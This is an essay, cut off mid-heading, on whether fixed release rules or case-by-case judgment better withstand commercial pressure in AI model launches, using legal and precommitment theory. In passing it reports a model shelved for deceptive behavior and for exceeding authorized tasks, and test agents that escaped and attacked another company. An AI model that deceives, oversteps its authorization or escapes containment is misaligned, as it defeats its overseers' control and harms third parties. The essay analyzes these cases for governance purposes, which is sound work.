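# Fixed release rules or case-by-case judgment: which holds up under commercial pressure in AI launches

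## How a release decision is made and how a release rule can fail

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models, test them, and then decide whether to release them to the public. A company can set a criterion in advance and hold back any model that fails it, or it can wait until the model is ready and decide based on everything it knows by then. Most developers do some of both. The question is which method holds up better when a rival has just launched and the release date is already set, and whether fixed criteria only make compromises on safety harder to see.

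There is no clean way to find out which method holds up better under commercial pressure. Major launches are few, and no company has run the same launch once under each method. Much of the testing stays inside the companies, as Kumari observed in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Worse, the two methods leave different evidence when they fail, so the failures outsiders know about are a skewed sample.

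### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full account of how the company prepares a model update. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, too eager to please. Engineers start with a base model already trained on a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal answers, and then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. For an update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one candidate.

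The candidate then goes through review. Offline evaluations, which use stored questions rather than live users, measure its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talk with the model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations test whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, and how it answers on subjects such as suicide. For its most advanced models, OpenAI adds tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, their preferences between versions and their patterns of use before someone decides whether to release it.

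For the gravest risks, developers have added a second layer, the safety framework, which is a published policy that ties levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and a procedure for changing the policy itself.

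Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to go ahead, and the board can reverse that decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". These provisions come from the April 2025 text, which OpenAI was rewriting by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

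Public release has become the last of several stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in sealed-off computer environments, use by employees, and external release. Each model undergoes a safety review before it can advance. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

### One launch, decided twice

A bright-line rule, such as "do not launch if the score is above 5%", is fixed in advance and settles the decision once someone has established the fact it depends on. Holistic judgment means deciding each launch by weighing all considerations at the time. Lawyers call the norm behind such a decision a standard.

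Suppose a company plans to ship an update to its chat assistant on Thursday. In a test of 1,000 conversations in which a user talks about stopping a prescribed medicine, the new version encourages the user to stop in 62 (6.2%). Under the 5% rule, the company cannot launch the update, even though test users preferred it, a competitor shipped on Tuesday, and the version now in use scores 7%.

Under holistic judgment, the committee can consider all of that. It may decide to ship the update because holding it back would leave users with a version that gives more bad advice. This is a good argument, but the rule cannot take it into account. The committee may also refuse to ship the update. It could refuse even a version that scored 4% if an experienced tester reported a problem that the test did not measure. Defenders of judgment value this freedom, but critics worry that a procedure that permits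 either answer will permit the convenient one when the committee is under pressure.

A measured rate of 6.2% across 1,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 4.7% to 7.7% (a 95% interval). Even a fixed rule must therefore specify whether it applies to the measured score or to the company's best estimate of the true rate, and only the measured score gives a clear cutoff. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for safety standards common to all developers, acknowledges that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

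### Precise criteria and blocking criteria

A launch-blocking criterion is a finding that stops a release until the developer fixes it, regardless of other results. The criterion may be a bright-line rule or a matter of judgment. People arguing about release rules often confuse whether a criterion is precise with whether failing it stops the launch.

A criterion can be both precise and blocking. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes one for internal use of models rather than public release. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of calendar days had passed, ten at first and perhaps ninety later. Anyone who knows the filing date could check compliance by counting the days.

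Release rules often include a precise threshold that does not itself block a release. In the *Preparedness Framework*, automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. When a model crosses one, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether it has reached the capability threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the group finds that it has, the framework forbids deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The score informs the decision, but blocking a release depends on two judgments, one about the model's capability and one about the safeguards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold"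 for cyberattack ability. Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. Such an alert is a reasonable thing to have, but it does not block a release.

The reverse combination, a vague rule that can block a release, stopped a major product in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and spoke of a "trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Although a trade-off implies weighing safety against other goals, OpenAI still stopped the launch. It is less clear how much this proves about resistance to commercial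 pressure, because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that autumn, so some of the outside pressure favored caution.

A requirement can also block work until developers provide an argument rather than a score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. Deciding whether the documentation is sufficient would take judgment, but training would stop without it.

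### What the pressure consists of

Commercial pressure is the influence of revenue, user growth, competitors' launches and announced dates on a release decision. It can be open, as when a sales team asks for a date, or it can come through the evidence itself. A/B test ratings, for example, indicate quality but also predict how many users will stay, so a committee that gives them weight may be yielding to pressure without noticing.

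Safety measures also cost money. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A developer that holds back usually cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. After OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, it complained of "a real competitive cost" and of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

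Companies' and their opponents' accounts of how companies handle commercial pressure both deserve some suspicion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that his company has many times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that it sometimes does this but says that at other times it does not. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 after OpenAI agents under test had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, but the allegation is unproven. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

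The losses from delaying a launch come soon and are easy to count, while the harm from a bad launch is uncertain and falls largely on other people. A developer that expects to be tempted to launch too early has a reason to precommit, which means limiting its own later choices. Newman and colleagues call risk thresholds one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse a release. They assert this without demonstrating it, and they add that companies should not set or police the thresholds alone.

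Few commitments are absolute. An escape clause states in advance when a commitment stops applying. In annawang's scheme, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with an emergency. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

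### How a rule gives way

If a company still wants to launch on Thursday after a score of 6.2%, it has four ways around the 5% rule.

- A waiver is a decision to proceed although the rule requires a stop, with the rule left in force. The chief executive signs an exception "for this launch only".
- Reclassification means keeping the rule but judging that the case does not fall under it. The company decides that the update is a "refresh", and that the rule covers only new models.
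- Redefinition means changing the text of the rule, or repealing it, so that it no longer blocks. On Wednesday the limit becomes 7%.
- Gaming means changing the measured result without changing the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. Engineers train the model on the wording of the test, and the score falls to 3% while real users get the same advice as before.

None of these failures requires bad intent. Some updates are minor, and some limits are in the wrong place. Even gaming can happen almost by accident. Suppose the true rate is 5.5%, and the team reruns the test on fresh batches of 1,000 conversations because it considers the first result noisy. Each run has a bit more than a one in four chance of coming in at or below the 5% limit. After three runs, the chance of at least one pass is about 60%, even though the model has not changed.

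Careful drafting can make some of these routes harder to use, though each provision usually addresses only one. To deter reclassification, Annawang wants to penalize developers who claim that a model falls outside the waiting rule and later find that it was covered. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when coverage is ambiguous. That makes clear who decides, but leadership appoints the group's members and its chair.

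An escape clause can look much like a waiver from outside, but it is written into the rule in advance. A company that uses an emergency clause as written has kept its commitment, even if the emergency is convenient. If the clause is broad enough, though, the commitment may never have constrained the company much.

### How judgment gives way

Holistic judgment has no written rule to waive or rewrite, so it fails gradually, through concessions that each look reasonable at the time. For example, a committee might accept a score of 5.5% in March because the update fixes a serious bug, then 6.5% in June because that is only a point higher. By December it could be shipping at 9% without ever having decided that 9% was acceptable.

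No single step in that sequence is a breach. A critic who objects in June has to argue that this particular point matters, against colleagues who have a customer waiting and can cite March as a precedent. Under a rule, the critic could simply point to the limit. But the March decision may well have been right, and a rule would have kept the serious bug in place. The problem is the sequence as a whole, which a committee that meets about one launch at a time never reviews.

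### Which failures come to light

A breach of a rule is often easier to detect than a lapse of judgment, because anyone who has the rule and the score can compare them. When a committee judges badly, its approval looks like any other, and nobody has reason to review it unless the harm is conspicuous.

This biases any count of known failures against rules, and can even reverse the comparison. Suppose that over the same number of launches, a rule lets through 10 bad ones and a committee using its judgment lets through 30. If outsiders learn of eight in ten of the rule's failures but only two in ten of the committee's, the public record will contain 8 failures by the rule and 6 by the committee, so the rule will look worse even though it failed a third as often.

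The public record also shows some kinds of failure more readily than others. Anyone can compare a redefined rule with the version published before it, and a waiver usually leaves a signature, at least in the company's own files. Reclassification is visible only to someone who knows what the model could do, and successful gaming may be invisible to everyone outside the company. So even if the record is full of waivers and rewritten policies, these may not be the main ways rules fail. The record also misses successes, because a company can quietly drop a model nobody has heard of. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had shelved Astra only after the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

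Better access for outsiders would help, though probably more with fixed rules than with case-by-case judgment. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to work inside the company, including Apollo Research, which is to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined. Apollo's job does not include auditing launch meetings. An assessor who did audit them under the same terms could establish from the test records that a 5% rule was broken, whereas the evidence for a lapse of judgment would lie largely in what people told one another before they approved the launch.

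## What legal theory says about rules and standards

Lawyers have argued for decades about when to give officials rules and when to give them standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Much of the argument carries over to AI launches. One large difference is that an AI company usually writes its release rule for itself, while a legislature writes the speed limit for drivers and police officers who cannot change it.

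### When it pays to write the rule first

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or other adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. For example, regulators can study a hazardous chemical now and list the permitted ways to dispose of it, or they can require "reasonable care" and let a court study the chemical after somebody has dumped it.

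Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards at three stages. Rules usually cost more to draft, because lawmakers have to settle their content in advance. Standards cost more to learn, because people who want to comply must predict what a court will later decide. Standards also cost more to enforce, because the court has to work out what the law requires as well as what happened. When people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content a court settles only after they have acted.

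Lawmakers bear the cost of drafting a law once, while the costs of learning and enforcing it recur with every case. If a rule costs *F* more to draft than a standard and saves *s* in each case, the savings cover the extra drafting cost after *F*/*s* cases. Rules therefore suit situations that are common and similar. Lawmakers who write rules for rare and varied cases spend effort on situations that may never arise.

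Suppose the company spends 400 staff hours on the 5% rule for advice about stopping a prescribed medicine, including choosing the test, checking it and arguing over the limit. Writing a one-sentence standard that requires the committee to block "unacceptably harmful" advice would take 40 hours. Each launch then takes 20 hours to review under the rule and 80 under the standard. The rule takes 360 more hours to write but saves 60 hours per launch, so total hours are equal after six launches.

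A company that regularly updates a chat assistant could soon use a release rule often enough to justify the work of drafting it. There are few flagship models, and if each one needs a new test because the old one no longer measures anything useful, the company has to redo most of the drafting work every time. The same rule can cover models that differ, but a score has to keep the same meaning from one model to the next. For example, a 5% rate of bad medical advice may be a much smaller problem in a model that only answers questions than in one that can also cancel a prescription.

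One of Kaplow's points bears on commercial pressure. Engineers who know the limit before training can design the model to meet it. Under a standard, they may not learn what the committee will accept until the model is finished, when delay is most expensive. A rule may therefore prevent some late conflicts over release.

Still, staff hours are a weak reason for choosing either method when a launch could do serious harm, because sixty hours of extra review is trivial next to the damage from one bad flagship release. Flagship releases are also rare and varied, so Kaplow's cost comparison mostly favors judgment for them. The case for a fixed rule there has to rest instead on the risk that the committee may decide badly however long it spends.

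### Taking a decision away from the committee

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), defines a rule as an entrenched generalization. The generalization serves a purpose but never matches it perfectly. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible people off the road. The rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its purpose does not require, because it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds. It is also under-inclusive, because it admits some reckless adults.

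Officials can treat such a generalization as a rule of thumb and depart from it whenever it conflicts with its purpose. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. In his view it involves no real rule, because a rule exists only to the extent that officials treat the generalization as a reason to act even where it gives the "wrong" result. DeCew, in a review of Schauer's book, stresses that Schauer does not regard rules as defective for being over- or under-inclusive.

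On this account, the 5% rule is working as designed both when it blocks the 6.2% update that would have replaced a worse version and when it permits a 4% version that worries an experienced tester. Both results may be mistakes, but the company accepts them because it expects worse ones if the committee decides which cases are exceptional.

Better drafting can remove some of the mistakes. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, and people who blame rules for being crude often confuse the two. A company could write in advance that it will block any update scoring above 5% unless the version in use scores worse. That is still a fixed rule, and it would let the 6.2% update through. But it would also let the company ship at 6.1%, then 6.0%, and stay above 5% for years. Drafters can only plan for problems they have thought of, and Schauer points out that even a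 rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can go wrong in circumstances nobody imagined.

The deeper reason to accept these errors is that rules allocate power among decision-makers. Schauer, who considers the usual arguments from certainty and predictability overstated, makes this case in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). His example in the article is a police officer who may ticket only drivers going faster than 55 miles per hour. She decides how fast a car was going, but not which speeds are unlawful or when to excuse a speeder. If her instructions were to "ensure safe driving", she would have much more to decide.

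Like the officer, a launch committee under a 5% rule can establish the score but cannot decide that 6.2% is acceptable this week. This limit makes sense if the company has reason to distrust the committee's judgment on launch day. Even careful, honest members may be short of time, or may all have spent months on the same product. A longer discussion or a larger committee might help if their errors were random, but probably not if the same deadline pushes everyone in the same direction.

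The analogy weakens when the company's leaders write the rule, apply it and can amend it. The officer cannot raise the speed limit, but a chief executive who approves launches can often change the release policy too. The rule then only transfers power from the executive on launch day to the same executive some months earlier, which is a problem for formal models of commitment. Schauer's argument is stronger when someone else controls amendments, such as a board that has no part in the launch.

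### Exceptions that let the judgment back in

Few companies would want a rule that allows no exceptions. Schauer describes an intermediate position in which rules have "presumptive but non-conclusive force", meaning that officials follow them unless they have an especially strong reason not to. For example, a company might block any model above 5% except in extraordinary circumstances.

But somebody has to check whether the circumstances are extraordinary. *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases* (1991), a response to Schauer, questions the idea that judges can "peek" at considerations outside the law without fully engaging them. A launch committee has the same problem, because it can't identify the rare case in which delay would do more harm than release without discussing the bug the update fixes, the waiting customers and the competitor's launch. The rule was supposed to prevent that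 discussion.

Schauer also describes rule-sensitive particularism, which asks officials to make the best decision in each case while also weighing the value of having a rule. One exception rarely does much damage to a rule, so at each launch the committee will usually decide that a large customer matters more than the rule's value.

*The Deceptive Nature of Rules* makes a related argument about drivers. Drivers who know that a speed limit is only a rough estimate of what is safe have good reason to judge for themselves. Some will correctly decide to exceed the limit, but relying on their own judgment brings back the errors the limit was meant to prevent. A launch committee that understands the purpose of the 5% rule can reason the same way, and a bad exception may look as well founded to its members as a good one.

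The two kinds of exception face different pressures. Schauer notes that admitting a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to involve less assertion of authority than extending the ban to bears, though he warns that this depends on which official mistakes one fears more. In a launch decision, excusing a model that fails the test brings in revenue, while blocking one that passes loses it. If the company permits both, it will probably make many more exceptions of the first kind. It could instead permit only the second, so that a score above 5% always stops the launch and the committee may also stop a model that scores below 5%. The committee could then still act on the tester's warning but could not excuse a bad score. However, the company would sometimes have to hold back an update that is better than the version in use.

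### The standard list of virtues and vices

The legal theorist Duncan Kennedy gave the debate much of its vocabulary. His *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) uses "formal realizability" for the degree to which a legal directive is rule-like. At one extreme, an official only has to check for a list of easily recognized facts and then respond in a specified way. The 5% rule comes close to this, while a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is near the other end. The usual argument for formal realizability is that it restrains arbitrary officials and lets people know where they stand. The drawback is that rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover.

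Kathleen Sullivan, a constitutional lawyer, grouped the arguments for rules and for standards under values such as fairness, utility, liberty and democracy in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992). Each value can support either rules or standards. Fairness, for example, can mean treating cases with the same score alike, or noticing differences between them that the score does not capture. Shiffrin summarizes the received wisdom in *Inducing Moral Deliberation* (2010) as the view that the merits of one form are the demerits of the other.

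Pierre Schlag's criticism in *Rules and Standards* (1985) is based on this symmetry. He argued that disputes about legal form use stock arguments that come in matched pairs, so a lawyer on either side always has an answer ready. Such pairs are easy to produce for a release rule.

| For a fixed release rule | For judgment |
|---|---|
| Engineers know the limit before they train the model. | Engineers can train to the limit and neglect harms it does not cover. |
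| Two models with the same score get the same treatment. | Two models with the same score may not be equally dangerous. |
| The committee cannot talk itself into a launch. | The committee cannot act on a warning that the test missed. |
| Leaders choose the limit before anyone has a launch to defend. | Leaders choose the limit before anyone knows what the model can do. |

Schlag's charge weakens any claim to know from a norm's form alone that it will work better. But one argument in a pair may still be stronger than the other in a given company. Whether engineers train to the limit, for example, is a factual question. If a company's scores were widely spread before it adopted the 5% rule and then clustered at 4.8% and 4.9%, while user complaints stayed the same, that would be evidence for the right-hand column.

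Kennedy saw the choice between rules and standards as part of a larger conflict between individualism, which he associated with rules, and altruism, which he associated with standards. Sullivan found no fixed connection between that choice and politics. In her account of the Supreme Court's 1991 term, conservative justices split over whether to use rules or standards. Similarly, someone at an AI company may favor strict rules out of concern for safety or because a clear rule makes it easier to get a product approved.

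Shiffrin disputes the received wisdom on different grounds. She defends some "fog" in the law because an unclear standard can lead people to think about what they owe others instead of checking whether they have complied. This is one of the better arguments for using judgment in launches. A team with a 5% limit may stop thinking about medical advice once the score reaches 4.9%, while a team that must persuade a committee that the model is safe has to keep looking for problems. But the argument assumes that the team wants to find them. A team with a deadline may put the same effort into finding reasons why its model is acceptable.

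Later scholars have doubted the distinction between rules and standards. Schauer had already treated his types of decision-making as points on a continuum, and Clermont's *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) discusses rules and standards under the heading "Supposed Distinction" before turning to binary and scalar directives. A release decision is binary, launch or no launch, but it can rest on evidence that comes in degrees. A company can therefore be strict about the decision while leaving itself a lot of room in how it assesses the evidence.

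### Crystals and mud

Rules and standards also change with use. Carol Rose described the pattern in *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* (1988), calling hard-edged rules "crystals" and flexible, uncertain ones "mud." In early English mortgages, a borrower who missed the due date lost the land outright, even after paying most of the debt. Courts of equity found this too harsh and gave late borrowers more time. Lenders tried to exclude this extra time by contract, but the courts refused to let them. Lenders then couldn't be sure when a borrower's right to pay had ended, so the courts developed foreclosure, which set a new final date. Over time, foreclosure also became subject to exceptions and delays.

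Rose explains the softening largely by timing. Everyone benefits from a clear rule before a dispute, but once one arises, a judge sees a particular person about to lose a house over a small lapse, and the general benefits of clarity seem remote. Kennedy begins with a passage about a similar development in contract law, the erosion of the rigid rules of the late nineteenth century.

The US Supreme Court made one such reversal in seven years. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was dangerously near had to stop and get out to look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), Justice Cardozo noted that this could be useless or dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the car. The Court limited the earlier decision and left the question of reasonable care to a jury.

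Standards can become more like rules over time. Kaplow observes that if courts follow precedent, a decision under a standard settles the law for similar later cases, much as a rule would. In *Rules Against Rulification*, Coenen studies this process in American courts, where lower courts develop specific rules for applying a broad Supreme Court standard and the Supreme Court sometimes tells them to stop.

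Release policies are probably prone to both kinds of change. A 5% rule is most likely to get its first exception when it blocks a release that looks harmless and would be expensive to delay. Under case-by-case judgment, a score that the committee accepted once can become the limit that product teams expect next time. Judgment may therefore turn into a rule, with a limit that reflects the pressure the committee was under when it decided the first hard case.

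Unlike the courts Rose describes, which gain nothing by giving a borrower another month, a company that excuses its own model from a release limit gains the revenue from the launch. Rose's mortgage lenders also had money at stake and kept pressing for clear dates. But inside an AI company, the people who want the limit restored may have less influence than those who wanted the exception, unless a regulator, a large customer or a public failure strengthens their position.

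### Where the discretion goes

The main argument for rules is that they constrain officials. Skeptics reply that the officials' discretion shifts to the facts that trigger the rule. A mandatory minimum prevents a judge from giving a lighter sentence, but the prosecutor can still decide whether to charge the offense that carries the minimum. Schauer's account is consistent with this reply, since he says officials under a rule will mostly be determining the facts needed to apply it. The police officer in his example has little discretion if a radar gun gives the speed, and a good deal more if she estimates it by eye.

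The 5% rule leaves many such determinations to the company. Staff must decide whether the update counts as a launch, which conversations belong in the test and what "encourages the user to stop" means. Suppose a reviewer rechecks the 62 failures in 1,000 conversations and relabels 13 borderline answers as neutral. The score falls to 4.9% and the launch can go ahead. The relabeling is gaming if the 13 answers were harmful, but a correction if the original grader was too severe. Only someone who reads the answers and exercises judgment can tell which.

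This objection is serious, but the rule can still help. The reviewer has to defend 13 specific labels, which is harder than defending a general view that the update is worth the risk. The company can also assign the grading to people with no stake in the launch and have them write the grading guide before the model exists. It can't take either step for the broad question of whether to launch, because the committee can't weigh a model's benefits before it has the model.

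How much the rule constrains then depends on how much judgment its trigger requires. It constrains little when the trigger is a phrase such as "has reached a dangerous capability". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes this kind of assessment, and Anthropic has had to make similar ones about its own models. Attaching a strict consequence to such an open question may even increase the temptation to answer it conveniently, because finding that the threshold has been reached is so commercially damaging.

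Discretion hidden in how a rule is applied can also be worse than open discretion. A committee free to weigh everything can record that it accepted a 6.2% failure rate because the old version was worse, and others can dispute that reasoning. Under a fixed rule, the same committee cannot give that reason, so it has an incentive to look for a technical one, such as a flaw in the test or a narrow reading of "launch". The record will then give the technical reason and may omit the commercial one.

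### What the theory implies for a launch

On these arguments, a release rule should hold up best when the fact that triggers it is easy to establish, the people who establish that fact do not answer to the product team, and those who want the launch cannot amend the rule. It should do worst when it covers rare and dissimilar models and the company's leaders interpret the trigger themselves. The most dangerous models are likely to fall into the second group.

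Even a well-designed rule is worth having only if it leads to fewer or less serious errors than the people it constrains would make. Suppose a company considers 100 updates, 20 of which would do serious harm. The invented figures below compare a committee's judgment with a fixed rule, and with the same rule when staff get around a third of its blocks, on harmful and harmless updates alike.

| Method | Harmful updates released | Harmless updates held back |
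|---|---|---|
| Judgment without pressure | 3 | 6 |
| Judgment under pressure | 10 | 3 |
| Rule applied as written | 5 | 12 |
| Rule with a third of blocks evaded | 10 | 8 |

Without pressure, the committee releases fewer harmful updates than the rule and delays fewer harmless ones. Under pressure, the committee releases five more harmful updates than the rule but delays nine fewer harmless ones, so the rule is the better choice if a harmful release is more than 1.8 times as bad as a needless delay. Once staff evade a third of the blocks, the rule loses that advantage because it releases as many harmful updates as the pressured committee and still delays more harmless ones.

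Staff might not evade the rule equally for harmful and harmless updates, though. If they evaded it only for 4 of the harmless updates, the company would release 5 harmful updates and hold back 8 harmless ones, which is better than applying the rule as written. Anyone who defends exceptions has to believe that the people making them can tell harmful updates from harmless ones as a deadline approaches. Legal theory can explain why that ability matters, but not how many people in a launch meeting have it or how much of it they lose when a competitor has just shipped.

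## When binding oneself beats keeping discretion

A company that distrusts its own launch-day judgment can try to set the conditions for release earlier, when nobody has a deadline to meet. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this kind of precommitment a standard topic with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and puts wax in their ears, so that he cannot steer toward the singing or persuade them to do so.

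### Which Ulysses the crew should obey

*Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of Elster's 2000 book, lists several ways in which people bind themselves. They remove an option, make it more expensive, delay access to it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. Each has a rough counterpart in a release policy. A developer could give an outside auditor a veto, promise to pay a large sum if it ships a model that failed its test, delay every rule change by thirty days, or withhold revenue forecasts from its safety reviewers. Field trials with savers have found that some people choose such limits for themselves.

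Pelc's article *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), which shares its title with Elster's book (2000), describes a puzzle he often gives his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Staff at an AI company can face the same problem on launch day, when the chief executive who signed the release policy asks them for an exception. Elster quotes an answer from Spinoza. The crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him, and kings likewise instruct their judges to ignore even a royal command if it breaks established law. On this view, staff should follow the signed policy over the later request.

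Binding himself to the mast worked for Ulysses because he knew in advance what the song would do to him, and nothing he heard there was a reason to change course. But a company learns a good deal between writing its rule and launching a model, and an executive who wants an exception may have found that the test is broken. If staff always follow the rule, they will sometimes enforce a mistake. If they consider arguments for an exception, they expose themselves again to the pressure the rule was meant to block.

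### Whether an organization can tie its own hands

By 2000 Elster had come to doubt that the Ulysses story fits political bodies. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the objection that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding.

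A rule that looks like self-restraint may be one group's way of binding another. Elster gives examples in *Ulises revisitado*, a Spanish version of the argument. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its consent, and the king had no part in that decision. Similarly, a 51% majority that expects to lose support can write its preference into a constitution and require 67% to remove it. A release rule may also bind others, as when safety staff restrict the product team or founders restrict whoever runs the company later. Such a rule may hold better than one a group imposes on itself, because the people it restrains can't repeal it.

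Elster's other objection is that a society has nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments. A person who inherits money can buy a certificate that the bank won't cash for a year, but a nation has no such bank, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. An AI company is better placed, because it could give a customer a contractual right to cancel if the company breaks its release rule, or ask a regulator to enforce the rule. If it only publishes the rule on its website, though, its leaders can still drop it.

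How easily they can do so depends on the details. Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 created a constitutional court that could strike down legislation, while Romania's assembly in 1991 kept a way to overturn its court's decisions. OpenAI's framework is closer to the Romanian arrangement because it lets leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, although OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Elster writes that India's parliament has regularly responded to the supreme court by amending the constitution, which is legal but defeats the purpose of having one. A company that keeps raising its limits defeats their purpose in much the same way, even if it follows the proper procedure each time.

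Delay is a partial remedy. Norway requires one parliament to propose a constitutional amendment and another to adopt it, so the politicians who want a change can't be sure of voting on it. If a developer made every loosening of its release rule wait six months, the pressure behind most requests would pass in that time, but a badly placed limit would also last six months longer. Elster quotes a warning about tight restraints from Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848. Tocqueville thought it safer to make orderly change easy, because the French might rebel if the restraint was too tight. Similarly, employees who can't get a bad limit amended have more reason to avoid the rule by calling the next model a "refresh".

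### Why a good plan is dropped when its date comes

Ulysses would have given in because the song overpowered him, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can abandon a good plan without any such weakness. The policymakers in the paper agree on the goal, know the effects of their actions, and consider the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains why this was surprising. A greedy despot or conflicting interests would easily account for complaints about government, but Kydland and Prescott found a problem even in a society of identical households.

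"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and the government protects them. Patents raise the same difficulty. After somebody has invented a product, the public gains most if everyone may copy it, but if the government allowed copying every time for that reason, there would soon be fewer inventions.

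In the general argument, a government chooses policy *π*₁ now and *π*₂ later, and citizens make a choice *x*₁ now that depends partly on the *π*₂ they expect. When the government later picks *π*₂, citizens have already chosen *x*₁, so it ignores the effect of *π*₂ on that choice. A planner who could commit at the start would take that effect into account. For example, a firm commitment not to build levees keeps people from building houses on the flood plain. The government and the planner would choose the same *π*₂ only if the expected policy didn't affect *x*₁, or if a small change in *x*₁ didn't affect social welfare.

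Something similar can happen before a launch. Suppose a product team announces an October date, signs up customers and books advertising weeks before the safety test. When the test comes back at 6.2%, a delay would break contracts and waste the advertising, so a conscientious committee may correctly decide that shipping is now the better choice. The team took those steps because it expected the committee to reason this way. If it had known that the score alone would decide the launch, it would have left time for repairs. Case-by-case judgment can therefore create some of the pressure that the committee later faces. Wiser members wouldn't help much, because the committee's reasoning on the day is already sound.

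This argument applies only when people can partly foresee the committee's decision and plan around it. If the pressure comes from a competitor's surprise launch, nobody in the company planned on it, and temptation is the better explanation. A known rule may also have a drawback that Kydland and Prescott's government doesn't face, because rivals who know a company will stop at 5% may hurry to take its customers.

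Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that work well in general, are simple enough that everyone notices a departure, and are slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress could legislate economic policy rules that take effect two years later. In AI, a test may stop being informative well before two years have passed. A delay of several months before changes to a release rule take effect would outlast most launch deadlines and do less damage than a two-year delay when the limit is wrong.

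### Why one lapse makes the next more likely

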